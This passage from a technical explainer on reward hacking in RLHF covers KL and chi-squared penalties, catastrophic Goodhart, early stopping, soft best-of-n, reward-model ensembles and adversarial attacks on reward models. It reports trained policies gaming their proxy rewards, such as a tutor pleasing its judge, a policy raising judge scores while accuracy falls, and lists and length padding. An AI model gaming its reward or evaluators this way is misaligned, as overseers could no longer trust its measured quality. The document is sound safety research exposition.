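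One remaining weakness is that the method averages the advantages of the eight dimensions with equal weight. If a lesson is one standard deviation worse than its group in accuracy and half a standard deviation better on the other seven dimensions, its overall advantage is (−1 + 7 × 0.5)/8, or about +0.31, and training makes the less accurate lesson more likely. ClinTutor-R1's veto and Macina and colleagues' correctness gate prevent this. The tutor trained with equal weights still became more accurate, rising from 85.7 to 88.6 in Gemini's ratings, perhaps because lessons with correct mathematics tend to be better in other ways too.

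### Simulated students and human learners

A tutor model rewarded for how it teaches can score well by looking like a good teacher, as the Pythagoras tutor did for its judge. A tutor rewarded for its student's results has to do more than that, but the student is simulated by a language model, so teaching that improves those results may not help a child.

The Llama student in both test-based projects stays fixed, and it "learns" only by having useful text in its context when it answers. It doesn't forget, lose heart or get bored, so encouraging it or returning to a topic a week later wouldn't raise the tutor's reward. Affirmations stayed near 2% of the tutor's moves, and Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their reward gives no incentive to build rapport. The masking also assumes that a student keeps only what it writes, but a person can understand and remember a clear explanation without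 writing anything. The steep fall in explaining may therefore suit the simulated student but be wrong for some human pupils, particularly beginners.

Chang and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated student, with a map of the knowledge that each problem requires, a record of what it had mastered, and traits such as perseverance and attention. When people saw one of its replies beside a real pupil's, they identified the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The replies were therefore fairly convincing, but this doesn't show that a lesson that helps the simulated student would help a real pupil. The trained tutor scored 11 to 15 points higher than its untrained version with each of three simulated students, but those scores came from the reward model used in training.

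Only ClinTutor-R1 was tested with people learning the subject. Two hundred medical students used it in an online demonstration and rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.42 for OpenAI's o3 and 5.67 for the untrained model. But they rated o3 higher for the experience of interacting with it (8.55 to 8.25). Three medical education experts, who read 100 dialogues, also rated ClinTutor-R1 above o3 (8.73 to 8.41).

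These ratings show that students liked the tutor, but not how much they learned. Learners may also enjoy being agreed with, so their ratings could reward the softened corrections that the veto was meant to prevent. He and colleagues describe the study as short-term and call for longer trials that measure learning. A test-based reward has an advantage because its central assumption is easy to check. Researchers could give human pupils the same new problem before and after a lesson and see whether the tutors that help the simulated student most also help the pupils most. Neither test-based project has done this, and the medical students took no such test.

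## Limiting drift with a KL constraint

Developers who can't improve a reward can still limit how far training pursues it. The usual method is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that moving away from the reference policy has a cost. For a prompt $x$, training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\tilde{r}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

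A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward. Some developers cap the KL divergence instead, or adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. The best policy under a cap is also the best policy for some value of $\beta$, so the same analysis covers a cap and a fixed $\beta$.

### The policy that training aims for

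The best policy has an exact formula. Moving the penalty inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\tilde{r}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

where

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde{r}(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence from $\pi^{*}$ is zero, which happens only when the policy is $\pi^{*}$ itself.

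The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde{r}/\beta}$ and then rescales. An extra point of reward makes a response 1.4 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta$ is 3, 2.7 times when $\beta$ is 1 and 7.4 times when $\beta$ is 0.5. Training only approximates this policy. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that sampling from it exactly is impractical because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write.

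Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers. A plain answer has a reference probability of 0.799, and its proxy reward and true value are both 1. A good answer has a probability of 0.2, and both its values are 2. An exploit has a probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 8 and a true value of −1. The formula gives these policies:

| $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True value | KL (nats) |
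|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 73.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 1.32 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 68.8% | 28.4% | 2.9% | 1.48 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 22.3% | 45.0% | 4.37 | 0.32 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 7.99 | −0.99 | 6.88 |

As the penalty weakens, true value rises slightly and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but it also prevents most of the possible improvement. The best $\beta$, about 2.7, raises true value by only 0.04, whereas always giving the good answer would raise it by 0.80. The exploit scores 6 points more than the good answer, so a penalty weak enough to make the good answer common makes the exploit even more common.

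### Why staying close might help

The argument for a KL constraint has three premises: the reward model is reliable on responses like those it was trained on, the reference policy produces such responses, and a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference still mostly produces them. If all three are true, most of the gain in proxy reward should come from real improvement in the responses.

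The premise about reliability is only roughly true, since even good reward models disagree with human choices on a fifth or more of pairs. Scores with that error rate still contain plenty of useful information.

It is fair to assume that the reference policy writes responses like those in the reward model's training data when people compared responses from an earlier version of the same model. This is doubtful for the LitBench reward model, which learned from stories that people wrote. A language model's stories differ from those even before it is trained on the reward, so the score could be a weak guide to quality even at zero divergence from the reference policy.

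One remedy is to measure drift from the reward model's training data instead. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe two such methods. DR-PO starts some rollouts from partial responses in the preference data, and BSPO discourages responses that fall outside that data's distribution. If the reward model were trained on LitBench, BSPO would pull the policy towards human stories, which may be a better reference point for creative writing than a chatbot's usual prose.

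The premise about small divergences is the weakest. KL divergence is an average over responses, so a rare response can become many times more common without changing the divergence much. In the example, the exploit became nine times as common with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

In practice, KL penalties prevent the worst outcomes. The language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies* used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to stand in for true quality. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this by about 7 points, to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it by less than half a point, to 16.81. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

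### What a verbal habit costs

The "galactic" stories and the replies beginning with "Okay" suggest a simple test of a KL constraint, which is how much divergence a verbal habit adds. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's stories and in every story the trained policy writes. The divergence is then at least

$$\log\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 6.9 \text{ nats per story}$$

This is the minimum because sorting stories by whether they contain the word can reduce the measured difference between two policies but can't increase it. A policy reaches the minimum if its stories have the same distribution as the reference policy's stories that contain the word. The minimum is lower for a habit that appears in only some replies. For example, raising the frequency of an opening from 1 reply in 1,000 to 60% of replies adds at least about 3.5 nats.

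Over a story of 500 tokens, 6.9 nats is 0.014 nats per token. Training depends on the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the total divergence. Suppose the word raises a story's score by half a point and has no other effect. The best policy then uses it in 1.2% of stories when $\beta$ is 0.2, in 13% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and in 96% when $\beta$ is 0.05. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Song and colleagues used for their tutor, the penalty for using the word in every story would be less than a hundredth of a point.

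A penalty strong enough to stop one habit would also stop a lot of learning. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ is 50 nats from the reference policy, which is enough divergence for seven such habits. A developer who sees only the total divergence can't tell whether it comes from better plots or from a favourite word.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

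A small KL divergence does not limit the average proxy reward if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning very large scores are not extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, any target $M$ and any small $\epsilon$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

The proof uses a policy that makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose that a fraction $1/t^3$ of the reference policy's responses score above $t$, for every $t$ above 1. The new policy raises that fraction to $1/t$ for one large value of $t$ and keeps the relative probabilities of responses on each side of $t$ unchanged. If $t$ is 100, responses scoring above $t$ go from one in a million to one in 100. The average score rises by about 1.5 points, and the divergence is 0.08 nats. If $t$ is 10,000, they go from one in a trillion to one in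 10,000. The average again rises by about 1.5 points, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. The larger $t$ is, the less divergence is needed for the same gain.

True quality barely changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the divergence is small. If quality is light-tailed and the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement in quality. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

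The trick fails when scores are light-tailed. If the fraction of scores above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, increasing that fraction to $1/t$ raises the average score by about one point, but the divergence is 0.94 nats when $t$ is 100 and approaches 1 nat as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, in this case, relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality, provided that errors are independent of true quality.

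The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A response with a probability of one in a trillion almost certainly won't appear among 100,000 rollouts, so training can't reinforce it unless earlier updates have made it more common. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow during training. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence, because once a policy gets most of its reward from rare glitches, finding more extreme glitches raises the reward more than writing better responses does.

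Their tests of real reward models were mostly reassuring. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens as well as ordinary responses. The scores from a model with 1.4 billion parameters were roughly normally distributed, while those from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for the sequences that Starling scored highest. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Selecting good ordinary responses would gain far more for the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

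Developers can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as Edu-RM's scores, which stop at 5, or a rubric score, which is a share of the available points. But limiting the size of errors doesn't help much if they are concentrated in the responses that training favours. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 8, and the exploit still became the dominant response.

Selecting for high reward can stop improving quality even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, if those errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores exceptional stories exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. Very high scores then come mostly from ordinary stories with large positive errors, and choosing still higher scores stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though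 reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### A steeper penalty on rare responses

Since the trouble comes from responses that were rare under the reference policy, a natural reply is to penalise those more heavily. The *chi-squared divergence* does this:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

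The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the probability ratio minus 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in this average, but only as $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, in the KL divergence.

If the penalty is $\beta/2$ times this divergence, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by

$$1 + \frac{\tilde{r}(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)}{\beta}$$

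where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the reference policy's average proxy reward on the prompt. This holds as long as the multiplier isn't negative for any response. Otherwise, the responses with the lowest scores get zero probability and the rest adjust. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, where under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The three answers from before now give:

| $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Exploit | True value |
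|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 46.8% | 51.7% | 1.5% | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 13.7% | 83.4% | 2.8% | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.19 |

The same $\beta$ doesn't make both penalties equally strong, so the fair comparison is between their best results. The chi-squared penalty reaches a true value of 1.90, at a $\beta$ of about 0.21, while the KL penalty reaches 1.24. The chi-squared penalty still fails if the developer makes it too weak.

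While no multiplier is negative, the gain in true value equals the covariance between proxy reward and true value among the reference policy's own responses, divided by $\beta$. A positive correlation there is therefore enough for an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* contains a more general guarantee, which applies to any policy that gives only responses the reference policy could give. If $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy reward and true quality under the reference policy, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations, then

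$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde{J}(\pi) - \tilde{J}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the real improvement, and the right side is the proxy's improvement minus an allowance for error that grows with the divergence. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.79, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.36 for the policy at $\beta = 0.25$. The actual gain is 0.58.

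The theorem also suggests a coefficient of $\tilde{\sigma}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for the penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A developer could estimate $\rho$ before training by having people rate some of the reference policy's responses, but a modest sample would probably miss a rare exploit. In the example, 500 rated answers would include no exploit 61% of the time. The proxy would then seem perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

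For language models, the chi-squared penalty's measured advantage over the KL penalty is small. With the best coefficient for each, the median score over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference could be chance, though the chi-squared runs varied much less (0.07). The team also found that chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which is useful when nobody can measure true quality well enough to tune one.

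*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same remedy, starting from the problem of missing data. If scores range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before training. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength reduces this limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. With a range of 8 and a $\beta$ of 1, the limits are about 3,000 and 9.

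Their main example can be restated in terms of stories. Suppose the reference policy writes a solid story, worth 0.5, half the time, and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. It also writes two unusual stories, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each once in 2,000 responses. If developers collect 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither unusual story appears in any of them. The comparisons then provide no evidence about which of the two is better, and the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

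When that happens, a KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.072 produces a policy that writes the worthless unusual story about half the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty cuts that to about 0.4%, and the policy almost always writes the solid story. Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 for the KL penalty alone narrows the gap, with stories worth 0.47 on average, compared with 0.49 for the combined penalty at 0.072. Huang and colleagues also built a more elaborate example in which no value of $\beta$ makes the KL penalty work.

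χPO changes one line of DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. The resulting policy provably competes with any policy whose responses the reference policy already covers well, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy.

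### Original stories are rare too

An original story may be as rare under the reference policy as an exploit, and a divergence penalty then treats them the same way because it depends only on probabilities. Suppose the third answer in the example, with a probability of 0.001 and a proxy reward of 8, is a brilliant story that deserves that reward. A KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 3 still limits it to 1% of responses. A chi-squared penalty is even less help, because it works by holding back rare responses whatever their quality.

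More data could justify a weaker penalty, but learning to write rare stories takes a lot of data. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the number of comparisons required to compete with a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's average probability ratio. For a policy that always writes one story, the ratio is 1 divided by the story's reference probability. A story that the reference policy produces once in 1,000 responses therefore takes about 500 times as many comparisons to learn as one it produces half the time.

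A KL penalty also preserves the reference policy's habits. Suppose 60% of the reference policy's stories end with a sunrise, and the reward model correctly scores other endings 0.1 points higher. With a $\beta$ of 1, the optimal policy under the penalty still ends 58% of its stories with a sunrise. Similarly, if the reference policy writes conventional prose, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy's prose conventional.

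The effect on variety is more favourable. Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps two stories $a$ and $b$ in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(\tilde{r}_a - \tilde{r}_b)/\beta}$$

If the reference policy writes nine forest stories for every beach story and the two score the same, the KL penalty keeps the ratio at nine to one. Without the penalty, the policy could drop the beach story and lose no reward. But when the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score changes the ratio greatly. If the forest story scores 0.1 higher, the ratio becomes 24 to 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and about 200,000 to 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.01. The penalty can preserve the reference policy's variety but does not encourage more.

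An experiment on mathematical proofs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) fits this account. The researchers measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, which depends partly on how varied the attempts are. Training with GRPO lowered pass@N for large N. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 stopped the decline but gave no substantial improvement over the original model, probably because training still failed to make unlikely correct proofs more common. The researchers treat the penalty as a supporting measure and add a separate reward for unlikely correct proofs. This is safe for proofs because a program checks them. For stories, the same reward would also go to any rare exploit that the reward model overrates.

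### The penalty in GRPO training

Recent training recipes differ in the strength of the penalty and in what it measures distance from. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes a GRPO recipe for open-ended text, with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Song and colleagues also kept a penalty, but made it very light.

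*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 in its GRPO baseline, but measures divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of rollouts. Without the penalty, the error grew during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. The penalty keeps updates stable by limiting each step, but many small steps can still take a policy arbitrarily far from where it started. If a report mentions only that a model was trained "with a KL penalty", readers can therefore infer little about protection from reward hacking unless they also know which policy the penalty measured distance from.

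GRPO also makes the strength of the penalty depend on the group. The original version standardises rewards within the group but keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. Dividing only the scores by their standard deviation is equivalent to using the raw scores with a coefficient of $\beta$ times the standard deviation. With a $\beta$ of 0.04 and the four bear stories from the first section, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.78, the effective coefficient is 0.031. With scores a hundredth as far apart, it is 0.0003. The penalty is therefore weakest when the scores are nearly equal, which is when differences between them are most likely to be errors.

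*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies another weakness in GRPO, which penalises each token for its own departure from the reference policy but doesn't account for how that token changes what comes later. Suppose two opening sentences are about equally likely, but one leads to a story much like the reference policy's and the other to a long stretch of unusual text. The penalty applies to the unusual tokens but doesn't discourage the opening that led to them. The paper proposes adding the later divergence to each token's penalty, as the KL objective requires.

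### Stopping at the peak

A simpler way to limit drift is to stop training when quality peaks. Developers save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, test each copy using prompts and a judge that training doesn't use, and keep the best one. In the story-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, this would have kept a policy that scored 58.9 on the external benchmark instead of one that scored 54.8. The timing needn't be exact. On the reinforcement learning curve worked through earlier, stopping at half or twice the best KL divergence lost less than 8% of the gain.

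The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly due to luck, so developers should measure the chosen copy again on fresh prompts before reporting its quality. A flawed measure can also lead to a bad choice, as when WritingBench gave a better score to a partly unreadable policy. People who read a few dozen stories from every saved copy side by side would probably notice both gibberish and a word that appears in every story.

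Because human ratings are slow, researchers have looked for warning signs of reward hacking inside the models. Wang and colleagues describe three. Activations in the policy's final layer shrink sharply as it starts to ignore the prompt and follow a template. In a reward model trained to compress its inputs, responses that exploit the reward show up as outliers. The third sign is the reward model's uncertainty, estimated from its last layer. All three cost less than human ratings, but they detect unusual behaviour rather than poor quality, so an original story could also be flagged.

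Developers can also set a KL limit in advance, based on how much preference data they have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which came to 5.7 nats in the earlier example with 15,000 comparisons. That is less than the KL divergence needed to make a verbal habit universal, but it would still allow a word to spread from 1 story in 1,000 to about 88% of stories, if the policy changed in no other way. The budget limits only how much the policy changes, so developers still have to check what changed.

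### Limiting best-of-n

Best-of-n also needs a limit, because a larger n makes it more likely that at least one response has a misleadingly high score. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except that its top 5% are worthless. Let the value of every other response equal its percentile, from 0 to 0.95. The average value of the selected response is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\; 0.95^{\,n+1}$$

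This rises from 0.45 for a single response to 0.62 for the best of 4, then falls to 0.07 for the best of 50. With 50 responses, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from the worthless 5%, and best-of-n always picks it.

Khalaf and colleagues study a gentler rule, *soft best-of-n*, which chooses response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde{r}_i}$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from a sample of responses with both a proxy reward and a true score. For soft best-of-n, this is the $\lambda$ at which proxy rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected responses, and raising $\lambda$ further lowers true quality.

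They argue that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best setting easy to find. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, for instance that quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If a reward model overrates two separate groups of responses, quality can fall, rise and fall again. Testing a wide range of settings is therefore safer than stopping at the first decline.

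In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the team made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of responses it scored highest. Soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ then scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting ignored it and sampled from the reference policy.

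The method needs true scores only once, to choose the setting. For stories, those scores would have to come from readers or a strong judge, so the choice of setting would not account for any flaws they miss.

Khalaf and colleagues' other method, *best-of-Poisson*, could help developers choose a KL coefficient before training. It samples a random number of responses, equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the one with the highest score. When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is almost identical to the best policy under a KL penalty, with KL divergences that differ by less than 0.01 nats at the same average reward. A developer could therefore sample responses at several strengths, have people read them, and see roughly where quality starts to fall without training a policy for each one. The samples approximate the ideal policy's output for a given penalty, but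 a real training run may still pick up habits that the ideal policy would not have.

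## Combining several reward models

A KL constraint limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but it doesn't remove those errors. Another approach is to score every response with several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine the scores into one reward. If a story scores highly because of a quirk in one model, the other models may not share it, and their lower scores will reduce the combined reward.

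Reward models that look equally good on test comparisons differ on other responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. On summaries and chat replies, the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with separately pretrained bases each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The training comparisons don't determine how to score responses unlike those that people compared, so each model extrapolates differently.

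### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ models give a response. The first takes their mean, $\bar{R}$. The second takes the lowest score, which is the worst case. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$\bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

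The sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The table applies the rules to four invented stories, with five reward models and a $\lambda$ of 0.5.

| Story | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good story | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Exploit that one model likes | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −3.5 |
| The same exploit, taken further | 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | −9.1 |
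| Exploit that all five like | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.8 |

All three rules rank the good story above the mild version of the first exploit. The mean fails once the policy finds a version that the one faulty model scores at 12, because a large enough error in one model can outweigh the other four. The other two rules still rank the good story higher. None of the rules helps against the exploit that all five models score highly. It beats the good story by 2 points under every rule, and its scores vary no more across the models than the good story's do.

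The scores also need a common zero point, because a Bradley-Terry model's scores have no natural one. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', taking the minimum nearly always selects that model's score, so the ensemble acts like a single reward model. Taking the mean avoids this because the difference lowers the reward of every response to the prompt equally. To align the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

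Judges that give verdicts instead of scores don't need this correction. The maths tutor was trained with the worst-case rule, so it earned full reward only if all four verdicts on its teaching were favourable.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In some experiments the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five small reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data with different random seeds, and used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

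The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With correct labels, all three combination rules prevented over-optimisation and ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%, but the mean rule over-optimised, unlike the other two.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. With the ensemble, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement.

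The team also measured how much the five models disagreed during training. When the labels were noisy and the policy was trained on the models' mean score, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, which suggests that the policy was finding responses that only some of the models overrated. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) likewise describes policies trained on an ensemble's mean as quickly finding responses that some, but not all, members overrate.

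Averaging the scores of models from different developers doesn't prevent reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models, including the policy itself, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

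These later results make the 2023 experiment look optimistic. Its labels came from one gold model, and the errors added to them did not favour any particular kind of response. Human raters make errors that favour certain responses, such as longer ones, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

### Exploits that every model likes

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used real human comparisons and found ensembles less effective. To test whether reward models that differ more protect better against reward hacking, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. In a *pretrain ensemble*, the five reward models come from five different versions. In a *fine-tune ensemble*, they all start from the same version and differ only in the random seed used to train them on the comparisons.

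The pretrain ensembles did better. When the largest reward models selected summaries by best-of-n with the mean rule, the chosen summary beat one from the reference policy 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. By its scores, pretrain ensembles over-optimised during reinforcement learning only when their members were the smallest models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more over-optimisation, probably because the larger reward model had learned some of the same errors as the ensemble.

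Reading the outputs revealed exploits that no ensemble had stopped. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After the policy was trained on a pretrain ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. But when the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely but also makes the summaries less useful.

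Reward models that share an error can agree closely, so their disagreement gives little warning of it. Suppose five models have all learned from ordinary comparisons that longer stories are slightly better, and they add 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 points for each extra hundred words. For a story that is 1,000 words longer than usual, they add between 1.0 and 1.4 points, with a variance of only 0.02. The variance grows with the square of the extra length, so a penalty on it eventually outweighs the added reward. But with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the combined reward keeps rising until the story is 60,000 words longer than usual. Eisenstein and colleagues give this kind of shared extrapolation as the likely reason for their results. An ensemble can estimate its uncertainty well for responses like those in its training data and still underestimate it for very different responses, which the policy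 moves towards during training.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each rollout with five reward models takes five times as much computation as using one. A *multi-head* model avoids most of this by sharing one large network among several small final layers, each producing its own score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared a model with three such heads to three separate reward models, using the lowest score in both cases. Policies trained with the two methods reached similar gold scores, and both did better than a policy trained on a single reward model. The multi-head version used less memory and trained faster than the separate models.

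*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten heads to one model and found that their scores for the same responses still differed meaningfully. But heads that share a network have even more in common than the members of a fine-tune ensemble, which was weaker than a pretrain ensemble in the Google experiments. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their model with a pretrain ensemble, so its savings may come with less protection.

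Ramé and colleagues applied weight averaging to reward models in 2024. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters, which leaves one model to run, so scoring takes even less compute. Like averaging the models' scores, this can cancel some of their individual quirks. However, a single model gives a single score, so developers can't penalise disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that weight averaging has the same limitation as other fine-tune ensembles, since all the models come from one pretrained base.

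### Alternatives to a larger ensemble

A Bayesian reward model also represents uncertainty within one model. An ordinary reward model turns a response into a long list of features and multiplies each by a fixed weight. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace both with probability distributions over non-negative numbers. The reward is

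$$r(x,y) = \sum_j \theta_j(x,y)\,\Phi_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present in the response and $\Phi_j$ is the weight of that feature for all responses. Training pushes most of these numbers towards zero, so a feature keeps its weight only if it helps to explain many human choices.

This reduced a bias towards longer responses that averaging tends to leave in place. On test pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123. With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model as the base, the method's accuracy on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless replies was 83.6%, compared with 72.2% for an ensemble and 70.3% for one ordinary model. With a newer Gemma model as the base, the advantage over the ensemble was much smaller, at 87.8% to 84.9%.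 The method can't distinguish a false sign of quality from a real one if raters reliably prefer it, because the false sign then helps to explain their choices.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead look for a reward model's weaknesses before training a policy on it. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and a second model $R_2$ scores poorly. As long as $R_1$ rates the response above the reference policy's average, the attacker's reward is

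$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

The attacks worked on three of the highest-ranked reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the attacking response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

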